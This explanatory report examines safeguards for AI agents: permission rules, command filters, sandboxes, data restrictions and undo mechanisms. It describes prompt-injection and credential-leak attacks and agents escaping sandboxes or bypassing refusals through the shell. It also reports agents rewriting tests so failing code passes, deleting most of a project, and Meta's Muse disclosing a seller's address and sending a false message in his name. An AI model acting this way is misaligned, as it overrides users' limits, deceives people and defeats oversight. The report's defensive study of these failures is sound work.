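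The orders to stop had the same weakness as the original instruction, since both were messages that the model had to read and obey. An enforced limit would not have depended on the model remembering or obeying it. OpenClaw can enforce some limits itself. According to a guide by claw-stack, if a user denies the agent a tool, OpenClaw blocks that tool regardless of the agent's written instructions. Better still, Yue could have connected the mailbox through an account without permission to delete, so that the mail provider would have rejected the deletion whichever tool the agent used.

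A complete ban would have stopped the agent from deleting messages even after Yue had approved its suggestions, which she presumably wanted it to do. An enforced "ask" rule would have allowed that, but separate requests for 200 emails would have made careless approval more likely, and careless approval weakens such rules. A single request covering the whole list would have suited the job better.

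Users may also assume that a limit is in force when it isn't. OpenClaw's documentation says that an agent run by one trusted person can, by default, run commands on the computer without approval. The documentation calls this a deliberate choice and recommends sandboxing for strong boundaries. Someone who writes "confirm before acting" but keeps that default is therefore relying on the model to ask before it runs a command.

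A model can also do harm while following its instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a security exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like a routine setup task, but one step sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude Code completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model had little basis for treating it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented the leak.

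### Rules on tools

A harness can check every use of the tools it supplies, such as those for reading and editing files. When Zhong and colleagues compared six coding harnesses, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot blocked these tools by default from reaching files outside the project. Claude Code and OpenCode asked the user first, and Cursor allowed access. Codex asked before reading such files and refused to change them.

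Coding agents usually also have a shell tool, which runs typed commands. The harness doesn't carry out the individual steps of a command itself, so its rules for reading and editing don't apply to them. In 77 reports, an agent did through the shell what a rule on another tool was meant to prevent.

An agent may work around a refusal without bad intentions, because it treats the refusal as one more obstacle to finishing the task. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

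A fixed rule can also suit one task and not the next. In 130 reports, the harness's policy was too rigid for the agent's task and either allowed too much or blocked work the user wanted. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Rules written for each task could reduce this problem. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model reads the user's request and writes rules for the tools the task requires. The rules can cover details such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary software then blocks any tool call that no rule allows.

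In the Lisbon example, the first rules might let the agent search for the organizer's email and look up flights. Once the agent has found the email, the model could narrow the rule on sending messages so that the agent can write only to the organizer's address. If the agent then needed to pay for a ticket, the model would have to propose a wider set of rules.

Progent treats these two changes differently. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current rules, P, allow, and let P′ be the proposed new rules. Progent applies the new rules automatically only if

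A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A program that checks logical statements compares the new rules with the old ones, so a model that an attacker has fooled can't quietly give the agent more power. If the new rules allow any call that wasn't already allowed, the update is an expansion and needs approval, which can come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. In the researchers' tests, 6% of updates were expansions.

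Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, in which attackers hide instructions in the information an agent reads. AgentDojo's tasks include banking, travel and office work.

| Tasks and agent model | How Progent handled its rules | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Kept the first set of rules | 39.9% | 2.5% |
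| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Approved every expansion | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Had a security-minded person review the rules | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | Approved every expansion | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | Approved every expansion | 70.3% | 3.9% |

GPT-4o completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the protection remained even when a simulated careless user approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, so it didn't depend on anyone reading the requests. That is encouraging because people often approve requests without checking them. The researchers got the perfect score by assuming a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments or add a malicious address, so it is less relevant to ordinary users.

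*Progent* is weaker evidence about an agent's own mistakes. A rule blocks a forbidden payment whether an attacker or a misunderstanding caused it. But if the model that writes the rules misunderstands the request in the same way as the agent, it may allow the mistaken action. The rules also help less when the agent's model already resists most attacks, as the result for Claude Sonnet 4 shows.

The protection depends on the quality of the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make errors when they write such policies by hand, and that Progent checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes to the user. In Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the attacker's tool closely resembled one that the task needed. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks as unrealistic. These attacks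 steered the agent to a different but genuine hotel, and a rule that allows hotel bookings could not easily distinguish it from the right one.

### Filters on commands

Most coding harnesses limit what an agent does through the shell by comparing each command with a list of patterns. A match can allow the command, block it or send it to the user. Zhong and colleagues found about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in VS Code Copilot and 120 in Codex, but ten in OpenCode and none in Cursor.

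A filter can catch an obvious error, such as a standard command to erase a whole disk. But many different commands can delete the same file, and one command can have different effects depending on its settings and the files it uses. Adding commands to the filter's list helps only with commands someone has thought of. Filters failed for these reasons in 52 reports.

Even a simple command can do something other than what its text suggests. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", a symbol that the shell also uses for the user's home directory. The agent didn't mark the symbol as part of a file name, so the command deleted the home directory. A filter would have to interpret the symbol as the shell does to catch this error.

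Filters can also block harmless work, as in Anthropic's example of a ban on all Amazon cloud commands. A narrower ban would let the agent list stored files but might miss a harmful command. A harness can't fully avoid this trade-off while it filters commands by their text.

### What sandboxes stop

A sandbox avoids the problem of wording because the operating system checks what the agent tries to access. If the agent isn't allowed to change a folder, the attempt fails whatever command it uses. A sandbox is the strongest of the four limits for files and connections, if its boundary is in the right place and the agent can't too easily get permission to leave it.

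A sandbox's boundary is hard to set because ordinary work often requires access outside the project. In 41 reports, the sandbox didn't suit the task. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running tests, building programs or using a graphics processor. Others let agents delete project files or leak credentials that were available inside the sandbox. When a command fails, some harnesses offer to run it again outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

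*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that many basic tests and builds need privileges that a simple sandbox would deny. In early trials of Cursor's sandbox, agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. Cursor's developers changed the harness to tell the agent which restriction had caused the failure and, in some cases, to suggest asking for permission. Agents then recovered better, and their scores on Cursor's internal tests improved significantly.

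Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures stops and the second measures approval requests. Both companies were describing their own products.

These reductions in interruptions are substantial, but they don't measure how much harm the sandboxes prevented or how many tasks agents completed. The remaining requests also matter more, since most of them in Cursor are for access outside the sandbox, often to the internet. A user who approves them by habit lets the agent act without the sandbox's protection.

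Anthropic doesn't expect most office workers to be able to judge a shell command, so it chose a stricter design for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has shared. In the original design, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception for an individual command.

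The stricter design caused other problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't use Cowork at all. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine but kept the agent's code inside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterward, but says this doesn't replace live monitoring.

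### Permission lists for connectors

Office agents often reach mail, calendars and databases through connectors, small programs that give an agent tools for a particular service. Many connectors run with the user's full access to the computer. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives each connector a list of permissions, as a phone does for its apps, and uses a sandbox to block everything not on the list.

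The researchers first wrote a connector that tried to steal an SSH key. Without restrictions, it succeeded. When they blocked its network access, it could read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. When they also restricted its file access, it couldn't read the key.

The researchers then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable connectors from two public collections. AgentBound blocked all the attacks in eight, some in a ninth and none in the other five. It missed an attack that told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payments went through a connection that the task was allowed to use. It also couldn't stop an attack on a database that the connector needed to do its job.

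Someone outside Anthropic reported a similar weakness in Cowork to the company. A malicious file could instruct the agent to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic's own service. The standard sandboxing software had worked as designed, and the error was in a component Anthropic had built around it. Anthropic now also checks which account a request belongs to.

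AgentBound also needs a permission list written for each connector. Bühler and colleagues had models write the lists from the connectors' code and sent 96 of them to the developers, most of whom didn't reply. The researchers report that 80.9% were correct, but this figure is based on only 21 clear verdicts, 17 of them favorable.

A second check better shows how much the limits might interfere with useful work. For 48 connectors, the researchers compared the generated lists with ones they had written by hand. The lists agreed on 96% of the individual permissions, but only 28 of the 48 matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions the model had left out. AgentBound blocks anything missing from the list, so most of these errors would probably stop a connector from doing something it should until someone corrected the list.

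The sandbox added less than a millisecond to typical operations and up to about 0.4 seconds when a connector started, delays too short for most users to notice. *AgentBound* did not measure whether agents still completed their tasks, so it provides weaker evidence than Progent about whether agents can still do useful work.

### Mistakes inside the boundary

Zhong and colleagues' reports suggest that much of the harm from coding agents could still occur if the agents were confined to the project. Among the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. The other 58% concerned the project itself, where a coding agent normally has to be allowed to make changes.

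A narrower limit can help with some of these cases. Anthropic lets Cowork users share a folder so that the agent can read and write files but not delete them. This would stop an agent from deleting files it was asked to archive, a mistake that appears in the incident reports. But unwanted writing was slightly more common in those reports than deletion, at 44% against 39%. An agent that can write to a file can usually replace its contents with something wrong.

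Limits on access also do little when the agent pursues the wrong goal using files it is allowed to change. In several reports, a user wanted the agent to fix a program that was failing its tests, and the agent instead changed the tests so that the faulty program passed. This took no more access than an honest repair.

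## How much does restricting an agent's access to data help?

Restricting access works well for data the task doesn't need, because an agent can't disclose something it never received. It helps less with data the task needs, such as a patient's date of birth or a seller's address. For that data, the limit has to control who receives it and when. There is good reason to think people share more with agents than tasks require, but little evidence of how many leaks any one restriction prevents in everyday work.

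Preventing disclosures is especially important because nobody can take them back. An owner can often restore a file that an agent deletes, but if the agent emails a colleague's salary to a client, the client may read or copy it before the worker asks them to delete the message. Asking the model to be careful may not be enough, since OpenAI's confirmation policy made almost no difference to how often GPT-6 Astra disclosed data.

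Some data is exposed to the agent before it sends anything to another person. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri, an information researcher at the University of Toronto, says that when someone connects a credit card, the agent can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can withdraw access later, but Bagheri says there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. For example, users of OpenAI's dots can stop a dot from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but they have to make a separate request to delete information the dot has already received.

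### Five ways to restrict data

Suppose the office worker asks an agent to book a follow-up appointment with a skin specialist. The clinic needs the worker's name, date of birth, insurance number and reason for the visit. The worker's patient portal also contains test results and old diagnoses, and colleagues can see their work calendar.

| Restriction | What the agent can read | What can still go wrong |
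|---|---|---|
| None | The whole portal, mailbox and calendar | The agent can disclose any of it |
| Withhold the account | Only what the worker types into the request | The worker may type too much, and has to enter the booking in the portal |
| Grant narrow access | Free appointments and the worker's free hours | The portal may not offer a permission this narrow |
| Release only the needed fields | The four details the clinic asks for | The agent may send them to the wrong clinic |
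| Hide sensitive content first | Portal pages without the test results and diagnoses | The filter may miss something or hide a detail the clinic needs |
| Control where data may flow | Possibly everything | The rule may name the wrong recipient or purpose |

Read-only access is a weak form of narrow access in this example, since the agent could still copy the diagnosis into an email.

The last restriction is the only one in the table that deals with data the agent legitimately holds. The agent needs the reason for the visit to fill in the clinic's form. It could then create a calendar entry titled "skin cancer follow-up", which every colleague can see. To prevent this, the harness has to allow the reason to go to the clinic but not to the calendar.

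A developer can apply several of these limits to the same task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes least privilege at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which details go into the call, and how much of the result returns to the model. A second agent that takes over part of the job should receive only the access that part requires. If it only compares clinic opening hours, for example, it does not need the insurance number.

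*ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a filter that sits between the agent and its tools, inspects each call and removes personal data the tool doesn't need. If the agent adds the worker's full medical history to a booking request, the filter can remove it before the clinic's system receives it. But the model has already read the history by then, so the filter doesn't protect the worker from the agent's own provider.

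### Finding the narrowest account permission

Many services let a user connect an agent through OAuth, a standard for giving an app limited access to an account without sharing the account's password. The service divides access into permissions called scopes, such as reading a calendar or editing it. Some scopes include others. For example, an app that can edit events can usually read them too.

MiniScope, a framework from 2025, uses this structure to choose permissions for an agent. According to Michael and Roesner, it treats the choice as an optimization problem and looks for the smallest set of privileges that the agent needs. Let x(p) be 1 if the agent receives permission p and 0 if it doesn't, and let c(p) be a cost that is higher for riskier permissions. A simple version of the problem is then:

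minimize Σ c(p) × x(p), where every step of the task has at least one granted permission that allows it

Suppose the patient portal offers permission to view free appointments (penalty 1), to make bookings (penalty 2), to read records (penalty 5) and to do everything (penalty 10). The first two allow every step of the booking for a total penalty of 3, so the program chooses them over full access. If the portal offered only full access, the program would have to choose that and could not keep the agent away from the records.

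The answer also depends on the costs. To find out when the worker is free, the agent could see either the busy hours in all their calendars or the full details of one. Neither permission contains the other, so someone has to judge which reveals more. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to settle such cases and doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. A worker who keeps medical appointments in one calendar and client meetings in another might well disagree with the default costs.

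The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that agents start with minimal access and request more when necessary. The office worker's agent could start with access to available appointment times and ask for permission to book only after the worker has chosen one. But each increase in access may require another approval request, which the worker may grant without reading.

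Access should also end when the task does. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each use of a permission from maintaining least privilege for as long as the permission lasts. An agent booking an appointment through a portal may have a good reason to open each record. But if it stays connected to the portal for the next six months, a later mistake or prompt injection could still expose those records.

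### Why a list of sensitive files isn't enough

Sharing the same information can be proper or harmful, depending on who receives it. A harness could stop the agent from sharing anything on a list of sensitive items, such as medical records and passports, but this would also block sharing that some tasks need. A clinic needs some medical information, and an airline may need a passport number.

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of this called contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Judging a flow requires knowing who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shares it. For example, a patient tells a doctor about a skin condition on the understanding that the doctor will use it for treatment.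 If the agent passes the same fact to the patient's manager, the recipient and the terms have changed.

A fixed list records only the kind of information, not who receives it. It therefore stops the agent from sending useful medical data to the clinic or, if the user makes an exception for medical data, lets the agent put it on the office calendar, where it is harmful. The list also misses facts that look harmless. Colleagues may need to know that the worker will be away all week, but a stranger could learn from the same message that the worker's home is empty.

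People also disagree about which data flows are proper. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would frustrate a traveler who books through a small specialist agency and would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share those details, so a company can't write one rule that suits both.

Workers seem to restrict some kinds of their own work data more than others. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), professionals completed simulated tasks and decided what an organization could reuse. Those who allowed AI systems to reuse their material released conversations with coworkers less often than finished work or written reasoning, partly because the conversations contained sensitive information.

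Information flow control can enforce part of this idea. In the simplest version, the harness labels data and tools as public or private. Public data can go to a private tool, but private data can't go to a public one. If the worker's diagnosis is private and the office calendar is public, the harness blocks the agent from writing the diagnosis there. The label has to stay with the information throughout the task, even when the agent summarizes it, because a one-line summary of a test result can reveal as much as the original.

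Two labels are too few for most offices. The clinic, the insurer and the employer's personnel department are all private recipients, but they shouldn't all receive the same medical details. The harness would need a separate label for each recipient or purpose, and someone would have to assign them. In the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, users could often label their own requests but not outside data or tools, so the office worker might have no way to correct a developer's decision to treat the shared calendar as private.

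### The Muse address case

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua reports that Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer arrived late at night. Muse then sent a message from Robb's account that read "Yep, I'm here!"

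The public account comes mainly from Robb and his screenshots. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating, and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorization it already had. *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) describes the address Muse shared as the seller's pickup address. If Robb had supplied it for pickups, Muse had a legitimate reason to hold it.

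Withholding the address would have prevented the disclosure. Muse could have negotiated the price and left Robb to send the address, which would have taken him one message. This is probably the best choice for someone trying an agent for the first time, as Robb was.

A seller who wants the agent to arrange pickups needs a limit on when it can share the address instead. Buyers who collect an item normally learn where to go, so neither the address nor the recipient was unusual, but the seller should have agreed to the visit first. A harness could enforce this by keeping the address out of outgoing messages until the seller approves a particular buyer and time.

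A filter that always hides home addresses would also have kept the buyer away, but it would have made every pickup impossible. No restriction on data would have stopped Muse from falsely telling the buyer, in Robb's name, that Robb was home. Preventing that message required a limit on what Muse could send.

### What people choose to share

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* examined how people decide what data an agent may access and whether software can make those decisions instead. The researchers recruited 205 US adults through Prolific and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant. They chose the tools and data it would need for some requests, then decided which permissions to grant for 20 others.

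The full set had 65 requests across eight areas of life, including health, finance, travel and work. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

How willing participants were to share data depended on the type of request. On average, they chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment requests, 48.9% in health and fitness, and 22.2% in finance. For hospital bookings, they chose it 54.0% of the time and chose to share the data just once in another 33.9% of cases. This suggests people will share medical data, at least when a hospital has an obvious use for it.

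Sharing also varied by type of data and by participant. Participants withheld a Social Security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it and a child's name in 65%, but almost always shared meeting details. Older participants chose "always share" less often, and those who knew and used AI more chose it more often. Participants who considered travel a sensitive area chose it for 20.3% of travel data, compared with 36.0% among all participants.

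Participants also became more cautious when the assistant mistakenly asked for unnecessary data. In that case, 25.6% never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% when it asked only for necessary data.

Even so, oversharing was more common than withholding too much. All but 3.0% of participants shared some unnecessary data, and none made the right choice for every item. Their choices depended a lot on whether they recognized what the task required.

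| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often participants shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some data, they usually let the assistant access it. This is a serious weakness of asking users to approve each item, because an agent's request can make the data seem necessary. The clinic's booking agent could ask for an employer's name, and a worker who doesn't know what clinics require might supply it.

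But participants also shared 38% of the unnecessary data they had recognized as such. Better explanations would probably help less in those cases, so the software would have to withhold the data by default.

The study's design could have biased these results either way. Because the setting was imaginary, participants risked none of their own data, which may have made them careless. But the researchers first asked about their privacy concerns and warned them with every decision that the assistant might request too much, which may have made them more cautious. Few real products warn people this often, so people may overshare more in ordinary use.

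### Predicting the next choice

The researchers then built a model to predict whether a person would allow or refuse each item. One part gave a language model the person's earlier decisions and details such as age and attitude to privacy. The other part based its predictions on the choices of people who had made similar decisions. The language model received the most confident of these predictions as further examples.

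The researchers tested this on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, using only "always share" and "never share" answers. The combined model was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions from the person and 77.7% with decisions from one to four requests.

Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 items, so a program that allowed every item would have been right 69% of the time. The model without any history was slightly less accurate than that, though it would have protected people far better. The improvement from adding a few earlier decisions is therefore more impressive than the model's accuracy without them.

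Accuracy also counts two different kinds of error equally. The model wrongly released 15.2% of the items people would never share and wrongly withheld 14.8% of those they would always share. Applied to the whole set, these rates amount to about 350 wrongful releases and 780 wrongful refusals. A wrongful refusal may hold up the clinic booking until the worker answers a question, but a wrongful release gives away the data for good, so a system should accept many extra questions to avoid one such release.

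Letting the model decide only when it was confident raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but it then decided just 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user. That would still spare the user a quarter of the questions. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the data involved, since decisions about film preferences are much safer to automate than decisions about bank details.

Averages also hide large differences between people. For 37.2% of users, the model released nothing they wanted to withhold. Participants whose choices varied from one area of life to another were harder to predict, and for one of them the model was right only 49.0% of the time. The model was often too strict with sensitive items, refusing to share payment details in 87.5% of the cases where people would have shared them. It was too lenient with social requests, releasing 23.3% of what people wanted to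 withhold.

A correct prediction may still be a poor safeguard, because the researchers counted a prediction as correct when it matched the person's choice, and people often chose to overshare. It would be safer to check first whether the task requires the data, and only then predict whether the person would agree.

### Hiding data before the agent sees it

Restricting data is harder when an agent works in a web browser, because the agent reads whatever is on the page. An agent that opens a patient portal to find the booking button may also read the test results shown beside it.

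For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who had used AI agents. Many didn't know what data the agents collected or where it went, and they worried most about screenshots. Some protected themselves by browsing privately, using made-up data, or replacing names with codes and restoring them afterward. The participants wanted control over sensitive information without having to supervise every step.

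The researchers then built PrivWeb, a filter that runs on the user's computer. It extracts the text from a page, and a small language model marks anything private. PrivWeb removes those items before sending the page or screenshot to the agent. It pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or refuse access to financial details, identity numbers, online identities and email addresses. It hides other private information, including health data and home addresses, without interrupting the user, who can choose to reveal it.

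This default suits the medical example fairly well. The agent can find the booking button without reading the diagnosis, and the worker doesn't have to answer a question about every test result. But if the clinic needs the worker's address, the worker has to notice that PrivWeb has hidden it.

To test the filter, the researchers recorded agents carrying out 100 kinds of web task and labeled 2,189 pieces of private information by hand. PrivWeb's model was 75.4% accurate overall. It scored 100% on health information, addresses and financial information, but 72.5% on identity numbers and 71.1% on online identities. Some categories had as few as ten examples, so a perfect score in one of them doesn't mean the filter will always catch that kind of information.

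A filter that is wrong about a quarter of the time can reduce exposure, but it can't be the only protection for data that must stay secret. This filter also can't read some embedded PDFs, a common format for test results. Users can click on an item the filter missed to hide it, but Zhang and colleagues found that they rarely did. Some assumed the agent needed the information.

A larger model, GPT-4o, scored 82.1%, but it runs on OpenAI's servers, so using it would send the private page to an outside company. A smaller local model was faster but scored only 58.9%. PrivWeb's chosen model averaged 6.4 seconds per page. The recorded tasks averaged 19 steps, so checking a new page at every step would add about two minutes per task.

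Fourteen people then tried PrivWeb alongside a version that notified them but gave them no control, and another that did neither. They felt that PrivWeb protected their information better than both alternatives, and they didn't report more mental effort. Thirteen preferred it for their own use. Notification without control made some people uncomfortable, and one said it was "almost better not to tell me anything at all".

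These ratings are encouraging evidence that people would tolerate such a filter. They don't measure how much private data the filter kept from the agents or whether the agents finished more or fewer tasks. A person may also feel well protected because they never see what the filter missed.

### Counting leaks and finished tasks together

Blocking an agent from reading any data prevents leaks, but it also prevents the agent from doing tasks that need the data, such as booking an appointment. A useful test therefore has to count both disclosures and completed tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

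The benchmark used in *ToolMinimize* addresses part of this question with 90 scenarios, each containing a user's request and labels showing which personal data is necessary. Sixty scenarios concern tool calls, 15 concern data passed between agents, and 15 concern the agent's reasoning. For example, researchers can use the labels to check whether a filter removes the medical history from a booking request but keeps the date of birth.

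But the benchmark uses prewritten calls instead of live agents. Its four "profiles", modeled on systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, alter those calls according to fixed rules. Researchers can use it to compare filters under the same conditions, but it can't show how often current agents overshare or whether an agent would recover after the filter removed something the clinic needed.

ToolPrivBench instead tests whether an agent chooses a powerful tool when a more limited one would do, such as opening a full patient record to find a free appointment. Its scenarios use five levels of privilege. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, human reviewers discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege. That makes the scoring more reliable but leaves out choices that office agents are likely to face, such as whether to view the busy hours on all calendars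 or the details of one.

A stronger test would give live agents the same office tasks under each of three conditions, with full account access, with narrow permissions and with filtered pages. Researchers could plant private details that no task requires, then count how many reach the model, how many reach another person, and how many tasks the agents finish. They would need to count the first two separately, because a filter on outgoing messages may keep a worker's private details from a client while the agent's provider still receives all of them.

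## Can an agent's mistakes be undone?

Many of an agent's mistakes can be undone if someone saved the earlier state, nobody else has acted on the change, and somebody notices in time. Edits to files and records often meet these conditions. Emails and payments rarely do, so it is safer to delay them than to try to fix them afterwards. An undo feature doesn't help users who don't know something has gone wrong, and in most public incidents where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

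### What a worker can get back

| The agent's action | What the worker can get back | What ends the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Archives 340 newsletters | All of them | Someone empties the archive |
| Changes a price in a shared spreadsheet | The old price, from the version history | A colleague sends a quote at the new price |
| Buys a €420 flight | Some or all of the money | The refund deadline passes |
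| Cancels a meeting room | A room, perhaps a worse one | Other teams book the remaining rooms |
| Deletes a folder that has no backup | Nothing | The deletion itself |
| Emails a client the wrong contract | Nothing, though a correction may limit the harm | The email arrives |

The worker can reverse the archiving and the price change exactly. They can only compensate for the flight and the room, because some effect remains, such as a cancellation fee. They can't recall the email or restore the folder.

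*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for reversing an agent's action exactly. Someone must have recorded the complete earlier state, whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A detailed activity log may meet only the first condition.

Researchers sorted 536 tools that agents can use through connectors and found that about 62% change nothing. Of the 203 that do, they classed 115 as irreversible and 31 as exactly restorable, using draft labels made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, also with AI suggestions, the new ratings matched 75 and were stricter for 67, so even people who work on this question can disagree about what counts as reversible. The figures count tools, not how often agents use them, and irreversible tool calls appeared to be rare in Anthropic's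 data.

The same action can also be reversible in one program and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web page, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three browsers lost unsaved text from an editor with formatting. Whether an agent destroys a half-written message by closing a tab can therefore depend on the browser and the type of text box.

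### Snapshots and rollback

Rollback depends on a snapshot, a copy of files or records saved at one moment. The harness has to take the snapshot before the agent acts, because a deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools built in three steps to guarantee that the snapshot comes first. A tool for deleting a database, for example, saves the database's structure and contents, then deletes it. A separate script can rebuild the database from the saved copy until the agent's work becomes final.

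An undo system can restore only what it records. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent with an undo log that records only the changes it makes with its own file tools. If the agent deletes a file with a terminal command, the log has no record of it. The developers added Git-based snapshots, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Git misses files outside the project and files the user has set it to ignore, which are often the sensitive or very large ones. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which the agent can delete.

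Rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi changed a text file as an agent might, sometimes added a later edit as a colleague might, and then tried to remove only the agent's change.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
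| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Changes nothing and leaves it to a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Changes nothing and leaves it to a person | Changes nothing and leaves it to a person |

The researchers got the same results with all four versions of the file. That is a tiny test, but the main result hardly depends on the sample, since a copy saved at nine o'clock can't contain what a colleague wrote at ten. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports the same failure in 300 tests on changes to an agent's own harness. Restoring a full snapshot lost later valid changes in every test. Restoring only the values the mistaken change had touched worked best, when the software knew exactly which values those were.

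Undoing an agent's action can also delete someone else's work, and the loss can be hard to spot. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an agent's tool created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also removed that row, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A check that only compared the result with a snapshot from before the action would have reported success.

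Rollback can't undo the effects a change has already had elsewhere. If a colleague has quoted the wrong price to a client, restoring the spreadsheet doesn't change the quote.

### Compensating actions

In the 1980s, database researchers developed a method called a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long job into small steps and pairs each step with a compensating action that offsets it. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the steps it has finished, normally starting with the most recent.

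Suppose the office worker's agent books a flight to Lisbon, reserves a hotel, emails the organizer to confirm, and then finds that the conference has moved to May. It can cancel the hotel and then the flight. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trip to show that some steps are harder to undo than others. In that example, the airline gives a refund, the hotel charges a fee, and the email can't be unsent.

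Compensation often has a deadline. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services tell an agent whether it can undo each action, and until when. A job that spans several services would have the earliest of their deadlines. If a trip's flight is refundable for 24 hours and its hotel until Friday, the worker has 24 hours to cancel the whole trip without losing money. Some services might reverse an action but keep the payment.

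The compensating action can also go wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* notes that clean-up code programmers write themselves tends to be complex and error-prone. The SagaLLM system instead relies partly on a language model to work out what information each compensating call needs, and the model can make up that information. For example, an agent trying to undo a mistaken hotel booking could cancel a different reservation.

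### Holding an action back

The harness can delay emails and other actions that can't be undone. When the agent asks to send a message, the harness puts it in a queue and tells the agent, which continues with its work. If the rest of the job succeeds, the harness sends the message. If the job fails, the harness discards it. Mail programs that give users a few seconds to cancel a message use the same idea, but they send the message when a timer runs out.

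Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix to do this. They ran 500 trials in which a job failed, timed out or became outdated, so its message should not go out.

| Method | Unwanted messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Return to a saved point and repeat the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong category | 300 |

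Every method in the comparison delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't avoid sending unwanted messages by blocking everything. Two older methods also sent no unwanted messages but needed more custom code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on someone labeling each tool correctly.

The test covered jobs that visibly failed. If the agent writes the wrong price in an email and then completes every other step, Atomix sends the email. A developer can add a check on the content before release, but the researchers didn't test whether such checks catch mistakes. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together, so it might send the first of two emails and then fail to send the second.

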